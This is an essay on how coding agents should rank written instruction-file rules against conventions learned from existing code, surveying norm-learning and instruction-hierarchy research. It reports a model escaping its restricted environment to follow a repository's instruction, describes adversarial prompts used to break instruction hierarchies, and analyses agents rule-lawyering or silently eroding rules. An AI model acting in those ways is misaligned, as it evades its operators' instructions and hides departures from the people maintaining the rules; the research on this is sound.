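# Precedence rules when learned conventions and explicit rules disagree

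## The conflict and the two ways of getting it wrong

A precedence rule decides which source of guidance an artificial agent follows when two sources require different actions. One source is the written rule, an instruction stated in words by someone entitled to give it. The other is the learned convention, a pattern that the agent infers from observed behaviour and treats as guidance. An agent that acts on both is a hybrid agent. Coding agents, which use a language model to write and change software with little human help, are one example. At the start of each session they load an instruction file maintained by the project's developers, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and then they read the existing code and learn its conventions.

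The two sources can directly contradict each other. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. One file forbids importing encoding/json in business code, the part of a program that does its actual work, as opposed to shared utilities. The package is the Go language's standard tool for converting data to and from JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data. The business code imported it in 107 places on the day the rule went into the file, and the count was the same when the researchers took their later snapshot. Suppose a developer now asks an agent to add a feature that has to read and write JSON.

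A rule in almost the same words appears in *CLAUDE.md*, the instruction file of new-api, a Go program that puts more than 40 AI providers behind a single interface. This may or may not be the project behind the count of 107, but its version of the rule is more detailed. All conversion to and from JSON must go through a handful of wrapper functions in one shared file. The stated reasons are consistency and being able to switch to a faster JSON library later. If everyone has used the wrappers, that switch means editing one file instead of a hundred or more.

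The agent could call the wrapper and leave the old code alone, or it could import encoding/json, as the surrounding code does. It could also call the wrapper and convert the 107 places in the old code, which nobody asked for, or it could stop and ask. Whichever way it writes the code, it can mention the disagreement in its closing message or leave it out.

Ghimire and Damian suppose that a human newcomer in this position would ask a colleague. The agent has only two conflicting signals, and often no instruction about how to rank them. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers conflicts between two instruction files but not between a file and the code. An agent without a stated precedence rule still applies an implicit one, because it has to write something. In Xu and Wu's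 trials, the agents mostly followed the file.

### How an agent learns a convention

The agent has to infer the convention because nobody states it. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe a way to do this that is simple enough to follow by hand. The learner watches others perform a task. If everyone it has seen in a given situation took the same action, it records that action as obligatory. Once it sees somebody act differently in the same situation, it downgrades both actions to permitted. It treats anything it has never seen as forbidden, unless it has an instruction or other evidence to the contrary. In their simulated supermarket, a learner that sees shoppers reach the baskets by two routes concludes that either route is permitted.

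A learner of this kind that read the 107 imports and found no wrapper calls would infer a duty to do exactly what the file forbids. Coding agents don't keep such a record of norms, but they also rely on observed behavior, and the procedure's weaknesses apply to them too. Scheutz and Little warn that an apparent obligation may only be the best action available at the time. They also assume that the people being observed follow the norms. If those people are violating a norm, the learner records the violation as the norm.

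Social scientists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people in a group are seen to do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve or punish. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) count something as a norm only if it has both sides. Enough people in the community must follow the instruction, and they must demand this of each other. On a warm day at the beach, an observer sees many people eating ice cream and many standing in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm, because people demand it of each other.

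Prohibitions are especially hard to learn by watching, because a person who obeys one typically does nothing an observer could see. Malle and colleagues therefore look to three further kinds of evidence, which are explicit instruction, open approval or disapproval (such as scolding someone who jumps the queue), and the consequences of the behaviour. For example, waiting in line inconveniences the person who waits and benefits the others, which suggests that people are following a norm.

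By this standard, the 107 imports establish a descriptive norm and very little else. A maintainer's comment rejecting or approving a 108th import would be evidence about the injunctive norm. The written rule is also evidence of a demand, at least on the day it was written. Malle and colleagues observe that when norms change, strong demand sometimes persists while fewer and fewer people comply.

They conclude that observation alone will not produce an agent that handles norms well, and they recommend a hybrid that starts with given norms and updates them by learning. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) presented an early system of this kind in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*. It ran on a Baxter robot and learned which objects it was allowed to pick up, collect or throw away. A person could give it a rule directly or give a verdict on a single object ("Don't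 throw this wallet away"), and it generalised from these verdicts. In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, the rules it induced were 99.5% accurate when it received verdicts on every block. They were 78.7% accurate when it received verdicts on a quarter of the blocks, compared with 58.3% for a system that assumed everything was allowed.

When a new rule conflicted with known examples, the robot narrowed the rule by adding conditions to exclude as many as possible of the objects it knew it could handle. Its designers reasoned that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it". When a person forbade something that the robot's rules allowed, either the rules were incomplete or the robot had misjudged who owned the object. The robot looked for new rules only if more than 10% of the verdicts contradicted its existing rules.

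This is already a small precedence rule. But the examples were permissions that people gave, and the robot never faced a community that demanded one thing and did another. Tan and colleagues left for future work both inferring norms from observed behaviour and resolving conflicts between norms.

### What a mismatch can mean

Back to the 107 imports. There are at least five explanations for them, and they call for different actions.

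The rule may be stale, meaning that its author would no longer endorse it because circumstances have changed. Xu and Wu describe a team that moves its code from print statements to a logging library but leaves the line "Use print() for progress messages" in the instruction file. The line is phrased as a command, but it describes how the code once looked. By contrast, no change in the code could make "Run the tests before you commit" false. The JSON rule would be stale if the maintainers had given up on the wrappers. The count is slight evidence against this, because the number of imports would have grown since the rule was written if the code had stopped following it, and it did not change.

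The rule may also be an aim that the project has not yet reached. Another file in Ghimire and Damian's sample bans the interface library MUI with the remark that "we are actively removing it", and MUI imports in that project fell from 132 to 74. Such a rule applies to new code while the old code is being replaced. Few files include such a remark, although existing code already broke at least 33 of the 184 rules in the study on the day they were written. If the JSON rule is part of a migration, the migration has stalled.

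The behaviour may also just be a violation of a rule that is still in force, by people who were in a hurry or never read the file. Ghimire and Damian confirmed a few such violations. In one, a change made with an agent's help imported an interface library directly instead of using the project's own wrapper.

Some rules also have exceptions that nobody wrote into them. For example, encoding/json can produce indented JSON for people to read, but none of the wrappers that new-api lists does this. A maintainer might well accept a direct call to encoding/json for that purpose but never have thought to say so. Some of the rules that looked broken to Ghimire and Damian had exceptions recorded in the settings of a linter (a program that checks code for forbidden patterns).

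Last, the agent may have inferred the wrong convention. new-api's rule explicitly lets business code refer to data types from encoding/json, which in Go requires importing the package. An agent that counted imports would then conclude that the code generally ignores the rule, when it might not. The mistake is easy to make. Ghimire and Damian's checking program flagged 51 rules as broken on the day of writing, and human review upheld only 33 of them.

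| What the mismatch means | What the new feature should use | What to do about the 107 imports |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is stale | encoding/json, like the rest of the code | Leave them, and propose deleting the rule |
| The rule is an aim | The wrapper | Leave them to the migration |
| The behaviour is a violation | The wrapper | Report them, and let the maintainers decide on repairs |
| The rule has an unwritten exception | encoding/json if the feature falls under the exception, otherwise the wrapper | Leave those that the exception covers, and propose writing it down |
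| The agent inferred the wrong convention | The wrapper | Nothing, if they only serve to name types |

In every row, the agent starts with the same two facts: a rule written in a file and a count of imports. A precedence rule based only on these facts will be wrong in at least one row. Always following the written rule fails when the rule is stale or the exception is genuine, and always copying the existing code fails in the other three rows. To do better, the agent needs more evidence, such as how the count has changed over time or what reviewers have said, or someone to ask.

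### Rule-lawyering and silent erosion

Rule-lawyering means using a literal reading or a claimed exception to evade a rule's purpose while professing to respect the rule. For example, an agent might avoid encoding/json but import another JSON library directly into the business code. This follows the literal ban on encoding/json, but it adds another place to edit when the maintainers want to change libraries, which the wrappers exist to prevent. The test is whether the action defeats the rule's purpose, so an import that only names a data type passes, even though it looks like a breach. An agent that openly departs from the rule may be making a mistake, but it is not rule-lawyering, because it doesn't claim to comply.

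The test requires the agent to know the rule's purpose, and often it can only guess. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of instruction files in popular repositories, found that 74.0% of directives give no reason. The JSON rule circulates both with and without its reason. The copy in new-api's *AGENTS.md* has the ban and the exception for types but not the sentence about swapping libraries. An agent with only that copy has to guess the purpose, and it may guess one that permits what it was about to do. Exceptions are common in these files, though. Zarzycki estimates that 53.7% of repositories with instruction files state at least one, so claiming an exception is not in itself a reason to suspect an agent.

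Silent erosion is a written rule's loss of effect through repeated departures, without a decision to change it. The agent adds the 108th forbidden import without mentioning it, and the next agent reads 108 examples. The rule stays in the file, so a maintainer who opens it sees no sign that anything has changed. The practical test is whether the rule's author would learn in the ordinary course of work, without searching the whole codebase, that the rule no longer governs. The author might learn this from a note in the agent's closing message or a linter that fails on every forbidden import. An author who hears of the departures and lets the rule lapse has made a decision, so the rule has not eroded silently.

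An action can fail one test and pass the other. An agent that brings in a different JSON library and explains in its closing message why this complies is rule-lawyering, but the author can see it. An agent that quietly copies its neighbours makes no claim about the rule but helps weaken it. An agent that obeys a stale rule to the letter passes both tests, but this is an ordinary error that does its own harm.

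There are five competing views on what the precedence rule should be. Under strict priority, the agent follows the written rule in every conflict and relies on practice only for what the rule does not settle. The opposite view is that the agent should follow the community's practice, because what people do and accept from each other shows which norm is really in force. A third view treats the rule as defeasible, meaning that the agent follows it by default unless the agent can establish a recognised exception. Confidence weighting treats both the rule and people's behaviour as evidence of what people want, and weighs each by its reliability. Escalation requires the agent to refer the conflict to a person before acting on it.

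## The view that the written rule always wins

The case for strict priority is that a written rule, unlike a convention, has an author. A project's version history normally shows who added the line about encoding/json and when, so a developer who thinks the rule is wrong knows whom to ask. Nobody decided on the 107 imports as a group, and they may come from many developers or from one who copied a file.

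A written rule is also easier to audit. A reviewer can check the agent's change against the line in the instruction file. If the agent was following a convention, the reviewer first has to work out which one, and that depends on which files the agent read.

The most important advantage for agents is that bad examples can't override a written rule. Scheutz and Little's learner records a violation as the norm if its only examples are violations. Bad examples are also easy to produce now. A coding agent that copies a forbidden import into 50 new files makes the import look much more normal to the next agent. Under strict priority, the copies don't affect the next agent's decision, because it ignores how common a practice is when a written rule settles the matter.

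### A formal definition

Let A be the set of actions open to the agent. For each action a, let v(a) measure how badly it violates the written rules, with 0 for full compliance, and let c(a) measure how well it fits the learned convention. The agent then chooses in two steps:

1. Keep only the actions that violate the written rules least: M = {a ∈ A : v(a) ≤ v(b) for every b ∈ A}.
2. From M, choose the action with the highest c(a).

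This is a lexical (or lexicographic) order, named after the way dictionaries sort words by the second letter only if the first letters are the same. No gain in c makes up for any increase in v. With a weighted sum such as c(a) − 10v(a), by contrast, a strong enough convention outweighs the rule. If every available action breaks some rule, step 1 still returns the actions with the lowest v. If the written rules are themselves ranked, the agent repeats step 1 for each rule in order.

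In the JSON example, importing encoding/json for the new feature has v = 1 and calling the wrapper has v = 0. The wrapper wins, and it would still win if the existing code had 10,000 imports of encoding/json. The convention then applies to whatever the rule doesn't mention, such as how to name the new functions and where to put the tests.

The definition leaves open which violations count. If v counts only the forbidden imports that the agent adds, the agent can leave the old code alone. If v counts every forbidden import in the project after the change, strict priority requires the agent to convert all 107, even though the developer asked for one feature. People who want the rule to win presumably mean the agent's own imports, but they have to say so. Under that reading, stopping to ask also has v = 0, so strict priority alone neither requires nor forbids it.

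### Computing penalties from a ranking

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, built strict priority into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. They started from the restraining bolt, a technique that gives the agent an extra reward for satisfying a formal specification.

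Rewarding an agent for compliance works badly for conditional norms. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two of the researchers, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. The rule is logically satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians, so the agent collects rewards for doing nothing and may learn to drag out its trip instead of driving to its destination. The researchers therefore punish violations instead.

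Their method, Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts, has five steps:

1. The designer writes down the condition under which each norm is violated, in a logic with operators such as "until" and "eventually". The norm "do α when β holds" becomes "eventually, β holds and α does not".
2. A standard procedure turns each condition into a small state machine that tracks the agent's steps and registers each violation. The agent's description of its situation includes the current state of every such machine.
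3. Each norm becomes a separate objective with a reward of −1 for every violation and 0 otherwise. A policy is a complete plan of what to do in each situation. Its value for a norm, V, is therefore minus the expected number of violations, with later violations counting for less.
4. The designer ranks the norms. The method keeps the policies with the highest V for the top norm, then from those the policies with the highest V for the next norm, and so on. The agent's ordinary task comes last.
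5. An algorithm works out which policies are best under some set of penalties and picks the one that respects the ranking. A second calculation finds the smallest penalties under which this policy beats all the others. The agent then trains on a single sum of task rewards and penalties.

The last step uses a weighted sum, which does not generally enforce strict priority. It works here because a small, fully specified environment has only finitely many policies to compare, so large enough penalties reproduce the ranking exactly. A different environment needs new penalties.

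Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy respecting the ranking always exists, and that any policy optimal under the computed penalties respects it. If every situation has an action that is optimal for all the norms at once, there is also a policy that minimises violations of each norm. The guarantees apply to optimal policies, so an agent that hasn't finished learning can still break the ranking.

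The method was tested on a small map where a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sundown, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas, one of which lay across the only route. With the second norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed that area and then avoided another, although the path through it offered more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The penalty for the higher norm is probably smaller because the merchant already earns rewards at the market.

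Another experiment changed the norms partway through. The merchant started under a ban on cutting wood. After 15 steps, a new norm permitted it to cut wood when it was carrying none. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and then obeyed the ban again. Designers can suspend a norm in this way without retraining the agent, though they may have to recompute some penalties.

The method is slow, since finding the two penalties for the market experiment took about two and a half hours. The designers also wrote all the norms themselves. The experiments didn't test a hybrid agent, in which learned conventions would rank below the written norms.

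Neufeld has since criticised strict ranking, with Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026). They imagine a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because any trip carries some risk of a collision. They also trained agents to play Pac-Man under conflicting norms about eating ghosts. Making the ranking stricter improved compliance with the top norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse.

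This objection applies to rules about outcomes that the agent can't fully control. If a coding agent's top rule were "never introduce a bug", for example, it would do best to write no code, since any code might contain a bug. A rule against a particular import doesn't create this problem, because the agent can always leave that import out.

### Fixed principles against bad teaching

Olson and Forbus (2023) tested the argument about bad examples with an earlier system. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, they gave a norm-learning program five fixed principles. Four prohibited harming someone, being unfair, hindering someone's freedom and hindering access to resources, and the fifth was an obligation to help. The program learned all other norms from the verdicts in its training data.

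To judge an action, the system first tried to derive a verdict from the principles and its background knowledge, and it used what it had learned only if it couldn't derive one. For example, it could derive that kicking a dog is forbidden because it is a way of harming someone. No amount of training data in favour of kicking dogs could change this verdict.

The test used 109 actions from questionnaires in research on children's moral development. Of these, 34 were moral matters such as hitting people, and 75 were conventions such as not eating with one's fingers. Olson and Forbus reversed the verdict on every action to create an "Inverted World", in which hitting people is obligatory. The program got all 34 moral cases wrong without the principles and 28 right with them. With the principles, it still learned 74 of the 75 inverted conventions. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which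 it classed as harm.

All six moral failures had the same cause. The program was right on all 27 cases that rested on a prohibition, but on only one of the seven that rested on the obligation to help. A ban on harm rules out every specific way of harming someone, but an obligation to help doesn't require every specific way of helping, so the program couldn't derive a duty to share. Where the principles didn't settle a case, the program followed the Inverted World.

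The test was small, and its design somewhat favoured the principles. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an action was a moral matter, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fit their principles, and they added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. Their result also doesn't extend to the JSON rule, which is a convention in their sense because it rests on agreement. In their program, enough contrary examples would overturn the rule. They make a case for protecting a short list of principles, but protecting every line of an instruction file needs a further argument.

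### Ranking instructions by their source

Language models use a form of strict priority called the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024. It ranks instructions by their source. In OpenAI's version, the model provider's system messages come first, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and the output of tools such as web searches.

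*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines precedence using a set of acceptable responses that each source, from highest to lowest, can narrow. Let B₀ be all possible responses, Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the i-th source, and Bᵢ the responses still acceptable after that source is considered. If any response in Bᵢ₋₁ also satisfies the i-th source, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. Otherwise, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. A lower source therefore counts only if the model can satisfy it without violating a higher one.

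When a coding agent opens a source file, the contents reach it as tool output, which ranks lowest in the hierarchy. If a comment in the file contains an instruction to ignore the developer, the developer's instructions take precedence. But the hierarchy ranks only instructions, and the 107 imports contain none. Tests of the hierarchy measure whether a model can stick to a ranking at all, so they are indirect evidence about hybrid agents.

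To train a model on the hierarchy, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, each with a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it. A second model then writes a lower-priority message meant to make the first model disobey, and tests and revises it several times. The first model answers the final version, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass the check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

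This training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of whether it follows the hierarchy. Human attackers who could keep refining their attempts succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The model's score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

Other tests have found much weaker compliance. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compiled 3,538 examples across nine tasks, including formatting rules, password protection and tool use. GPT-4o scored 91.9 when it received the instructions in a single message without conflicts, and 70.0 when a lower-priority instruction contradicted a higher-priority one. The best open model scored 47.8 under conflict. These models are now old, and as *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out, the tool-use tasks supplied ready-made tool output instead of letting the model run the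 tools.

More recent results vary widely between models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models contradictory instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in prose. Each model followed more than 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When the system and user messages conflicted, 10% to 96% of responses followed the system message, depending on the model. Three models followed an instruction less often when it was in the system message than when it was the first of two conflicting instructions in a single user message.

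Models follow rankings with many levels even less reliably. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attached explicit priority numbers to conflicting instructions, with up to 12 levels. Half of the tasks were programming problems with conflicting code style rules. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. The scoring was strict, since a response had to satisfy every instruction that should win. But in a follow-up test, five of six models switched between pass and fail on at least 8% of programming tasks when the priority numbers changed slightly but kept the same order, even though strict priority depends only on the order.

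### Stale rules and gaps in the text

Even an agent that applied strict priority perfectly would obey a stale rule for as long as it stayed in the file. Xu and Wu's team, for example, moved to a logging library but left in the line about using print(). Every file the agent reads is evidence that the line is out of date, but strict priority excludes this evidence because the agent consults practice only to break ties. The agent keeps adding print statements, and over time the code contradicts the rule less clearly. Current coding agents often do follow stale files.

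Strict priority also protects only what the rule's text covers. Suppose the JSON rule bans encoding/json by name and gives no reason. Calling the wrapper and importing a different JSON library directly then both have v = 0, so the agent chooses between them by convention. The surrounding code imports its JSON library directly, so the agent imports the different library. It has followed the ranking exactly and defeated the rule's purpose, without looking for a loophole. Olson and Forbus's program failed in the same way when its duty to help didn't cover a particular case and it followed the bad examples instead.

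A more detailed rule would close this gap. The full rule in new-api requires the wrappers for all JSON conversion, so using the other library would violate it. But rule writers can't foresee every case, and an agent that interprets rules by their purpose is doing more than comparing violations of the text.

### Declaring a priority and securing it

A designer can also declare that the written rule wins and find that the agent does something else. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model has to find the relevant instructions, work out which of them prevail, and produce a response that follows only those. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a failure that OpenAI reported, in which a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed a public code repository's instruction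 to submit results there, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so.

In *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the Aithos Foundation measured how much explicit instructions help. The test places a model in a simulated business with access to tools such as email and customer records, and gives it an instruction that would often be harmless but in this situation requires it to break EU law. In one scenario, a telecom company's agent is supposed to handle a plan upgrade and also collect data on the customer's lifestyle for advertisers. The model passes if a panel of AI models judges that it refused the illegal act.

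The foundation then expanded the system prompt to include the jurisdiction, an instruction to follow EU law and the provider's usage policy, the text of the relevant statutes, and worked examples of the breaches being tested. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%.

One reader objected that the deployer in these scenarios orders the illegal act while also telling the agent to obey the law. Another replied that this is realistic, because a company's legal department might write one instruction and its marketing department the other. Both points seem right. The result shows that putting a rule in the prompt, even with its full text and examples, doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. But because the conflict is between two written instructions, the result doesn't show how often agents would break the law merely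 because others do.

The foundation tested prompts without other safeguards. If a program can check a rule, the project doesn't have to rely on the model to follow it. A linter that rejects every new import of encoding/json enforces the JSON rule whatever the agent does. Few checks are this simple, but imperfect ones can also help. When Guo and colleagues had a second copy of their trained model check its responses, the human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%.

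### Who may change the rule

Defenders of strict priority accept that a stale rule should be changed, but they think this is the job of the rule's author. An agent that stops following a rule because it looks stale has in effect repealed the rule, and may have mistaken an unfinished migration for an abandoned rule. This argument depends on a distinction that *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* draws between the authority to direct a task and the authority to amend, suspend or revoke it. Likewise, a developer who may ask for a new feature may not be entitled to drop the project's JSON rule, and the existing code has no authority to drop it.

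The reply is most convincing when obeying the rule in the meantime does little harm. Calling a wrapper that still works is almost harmless, even if the maintainers no longer care about it. Using print() can do more harm if the people running the program read only the logs and miss the messages.

The view also assumes that the author finds out when a rule has gone stale. If an agent silently works around the problems the rule causes, the author loses one of the main reasons to revisit it. A human developer would probably complain. An agent under strict priority can do the equivalent by following the rule and noting in its closing message that the rest of the code does something else. This breaks no written rule and leaves the decision with the author. But if the author has left the project and nobody has taken over the file, no one who can act on the note will see it, and the agent will keep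 following the stale rule.

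## The view that the community's practice wins

A road has a posted speed limit of 65 miles per hour, but everyone drives at 75 and honks at anyone who keeps to 65. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that a law and an unwritten standard can conflict while people's reactions support both. If practice wins, a newcomer should drive at 75, and the agent in the JSON example should import encoding/json like the rest of the code.

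The view is most attractive in cases where giving explicit rules strict priority works worst. If a rule's author has left the project and everyone still working on it does something else, obeying the rule may serve nobody. A defender of practice goes further and says that it is no longer a rule of the project. Supporting that claim requires a theory of what makes something a group's rule, and the best candidate comes from the study of law.

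### Norms as patterns of enforcement

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model a society without police or any other central enforcer. The only deterrent is collective punishment, such as people independently refusing to deal with a wrongdoer. They show that this can deter wrongdoing in equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour if everyone else keeps theirs the same. In a later paper, they object to theories that assume people comply, either because a government imposes penalties or because people like following rules.

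In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) apply this account to language models. They treat norms as equilibria that last because a group's members sanction violations. A sanction is any act that conveys approval or disapproval, such as rejecting a code change or pointedly ignoring it.

The argument for putting practice first then runs as follows:

1. A group's norms are the standards that its members enforce on one another.
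2. Writing a standard down does not enforce it.
3. So a written rule that nobody enforces is not one of the group's norms.
4. An agent working in a group should follow the norms in force there.
5. What the members do shows which norms are in force.
6. So when a written rule conflicts with practice, the agent should follow practice.

Defining norms by enforcement is a defensible choice, and it is close to Malle and colleagues' definition. The argument becomes prescriptive only when it moves from what a group enforces to what an agent should do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) supports this step by warning that agents that don't recognize norms could weaken the informal understandings on which social order rests. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, and that AI systems should adapt as a society's norms change.

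Neither argument shows that an agent should follow the community's practice over the written rule. An instruction file is also a request from the people the agent works for. If a manager asks an employee to use the wrapper, the employee can't normally refuse just because colleagues have ignored the same request.

Written rules also matter on the enforcement account, because people can punish together only if they agree on what deserves punishment. According to a summary on Econlib, an economics website, Hadfield and Weingast think law differs from other social order because a commonly known institution classifies conduct as acceptable or not. As Leibo and colleagues describe it, medieval Iceland had no executive to enforce the law. Victims prosecuted offenders themselves, and could sell the right to collect a fine to someone better able to enforce it. But an elected "law speaker" memorised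 the law, recited it and settled disputes about what it was. A line in an instruction file serves a similar purpose when a reviewer cites it to reject an import.

The weakest premise is that people's behaviour shows which norms are in force. The theory behind the argument is about enforcement, which is different from behaviour.

### Why unwritten norms tend to prevail

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why people often follow unwritten norms when these conflict with stated ones. It models human decisions as pattern completion, the way a language model continues a text. In this model, a person works out what someone like them does in a situation like theirs, and then does it.

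In this theory, explicit norms are those people can state precisely in words, and implicit norms are those they can't. Laws are explicit, while the norm for how close to stand to someone in conversation is implicit, because people recognise the wrong distance but have no agreed way of stating the right one.

A person stores a new explicit norm as a memory, and it affects behaviour only when the person recalls it and attends to it. The equivalent in a language model is text in the prompt. An implicit norm works without recall because it is part of the network that completes the patterns, like the weights a model acquires in training. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one.

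Leibo and colleagues write that implicit norms "appear to take precedence" when they conflict with explicit ones. They argue that people can talk themselves out of an explicit norm. For example, someone who feels obliged to give money to relieve poverty far away may reflect that much richer people don't give, and conclude that the obligation no longer holds. Implicit norms barely respond to argument. In studies of what psychologists call moral dumbfounding, people condemned acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and continued to condemn them after running out of reasons. Leibo and colleagues see the same effect in language models, where training that changes the weights shapes behaviour more robustly than a prompt does.

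The 2024 version of the theory restricts the claim to private behaviour. When others are watching, people tend to follow whichever norm better protects them from disapproval, and a law backed by the state usually overrides an implicit norm. People may at first obey a new law only near its enforcers, but after enough repetition they may obey it when alone too.

All of this describes what people tend to do and does not recommend it. A correct prediction that drivers will drive at 75, for example, gives them no reason to do so. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour, and they discuss campaigns against norms that support child marriage.

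The theory also fits the JSON example less well than it first seems to. "Import encoding/json" is easy to state, so by the theory's own definition it isn't an implicit norm, and arguably neither is "drive at 75". A coding agent reads both the instruction file and the surrounding code as text in its context, while its weights are likely to contain the general habit of Go programmers, who use encoding/json because it is the standard package. If the mechanism carries over, it would pull an agent towards that package even in a project whose code never imports it.

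### Learning from behaviour or from sanctions

The theory defines sensitivity to convention and sensitivity to sanctions separately. Both definitions start with an actor that remembers people responding to a situation with action a. In the first, a fraction f of those memories is replaced with memories of another action, a′. An actor sensitive to convention becomes more likely to choose a′ as f rises, and prefers a′ to a when f reaches 1. In the second, the remembered actions stay the same, but a record is added that somebody disapproved of a. An actor sensitive to sanctions then becomes less likely to choose a.

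The difference matters for the JSON rule. If contributors had added all 107 imports after the rule went into the file, and a maintainer who knew the rule had approved each one, that would be good evidence that the project no longer enforces it. If the contributors had merged the same imports without review, the code would be identical, but nobody would have approved them. An agent that reads only the code can't tell these histories apart. Some coding agents have a standing instruction to follow existing code, which directs them to what people did and not to how others reacted.

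The actual history supports the practice view even less. The original 107 imports predate the rule, so whoever accepted them was not setting it aside. The count may have stayed steady since then because nobody needed new JSON code, or because reviewers enforced the rule and rejected new imports.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and colleagues say they want AI systems to have normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) presents an earlier system that used records of sanctions to learn which behaviour a group approves of.

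Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish what a group enforces from what its members merely happen to do. A newcomer model joined two others to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms were deliberately arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Newcomers with only a memory of past discussions largely failed to learn the norms. They did better when an added component edited their messages to fit the norm, although the results varied widely by norm and by model.

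The researchers then gave the other models personal quirks that nobody enforced. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more quirks it copied. In one case the norm was to include a particular symbol, and the inferred rule also required a second symbol, the word "side" and the nonsense word "velmish". Components that took sanctions into account copied the quirks somewhat less.

Making the quirks more burdensome didn't help. With responses limited to 200 words and quirks such as opening with a sonnet, the strongest model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer of them when copying has a downside.

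### How well agents read a community

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same ability in a simulated space where agents move around. A newcomer enters a café, a clothing store or a similar place laid out as a grid, with a task such as taking a seat and then leaving. Five to nine other agents are there, and a hidden norm applies to everyone. It might prescribe which door to use, when to move, how to queue or who may take which seat. The 50 norms are all arbitrary, so a model can't recall them from training. An agent can make a forbidden move, but a red X that the others can see then marks it for one step.

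The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, and updates a written statement of its belief at every step. The researchers then fix that belief and test the newcomer with new starting positions and goals. It succeeds only if it finishes the task without violating the norm. The shortest route always violates the norm, so an agent that heads straight for its goal fails.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests in the layout where it had learned the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Opus 5 did nearly as well in unfamiliar layouts, at 51.3%. It completed 95.7% of the tasks if violations are ignored, so the tasks themselves were easy for it. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. Human participants reached 88.0%, but that figure uses the best of about four attempts at each norm, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but doesn't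 measure how well a typical person does.

The models' beliefs improved most after they received a red X for their own mistakes, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after they watched other agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over 56 steps, it saw 173 moves that broke this supposed norm without penalty, but it kept the belief until one of its own moves was penalized.

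The design may explain part of this, because the newcomer had a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of ordinary behaviour. Even so, it could see about 30 of the 173 moves at a time, on average. The ten-step limit also can't explain why the models learned less from other agents' violations, because those stayed on the record.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on some norms and tested it on other norms of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others.

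One result is more encouraging than those of Wynn and colleagues. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no sanctions. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. The model's task was easier in one respect, because a red X marks a particular move, while "No response" doesn't show the newcomer what was wrong with a whole message.

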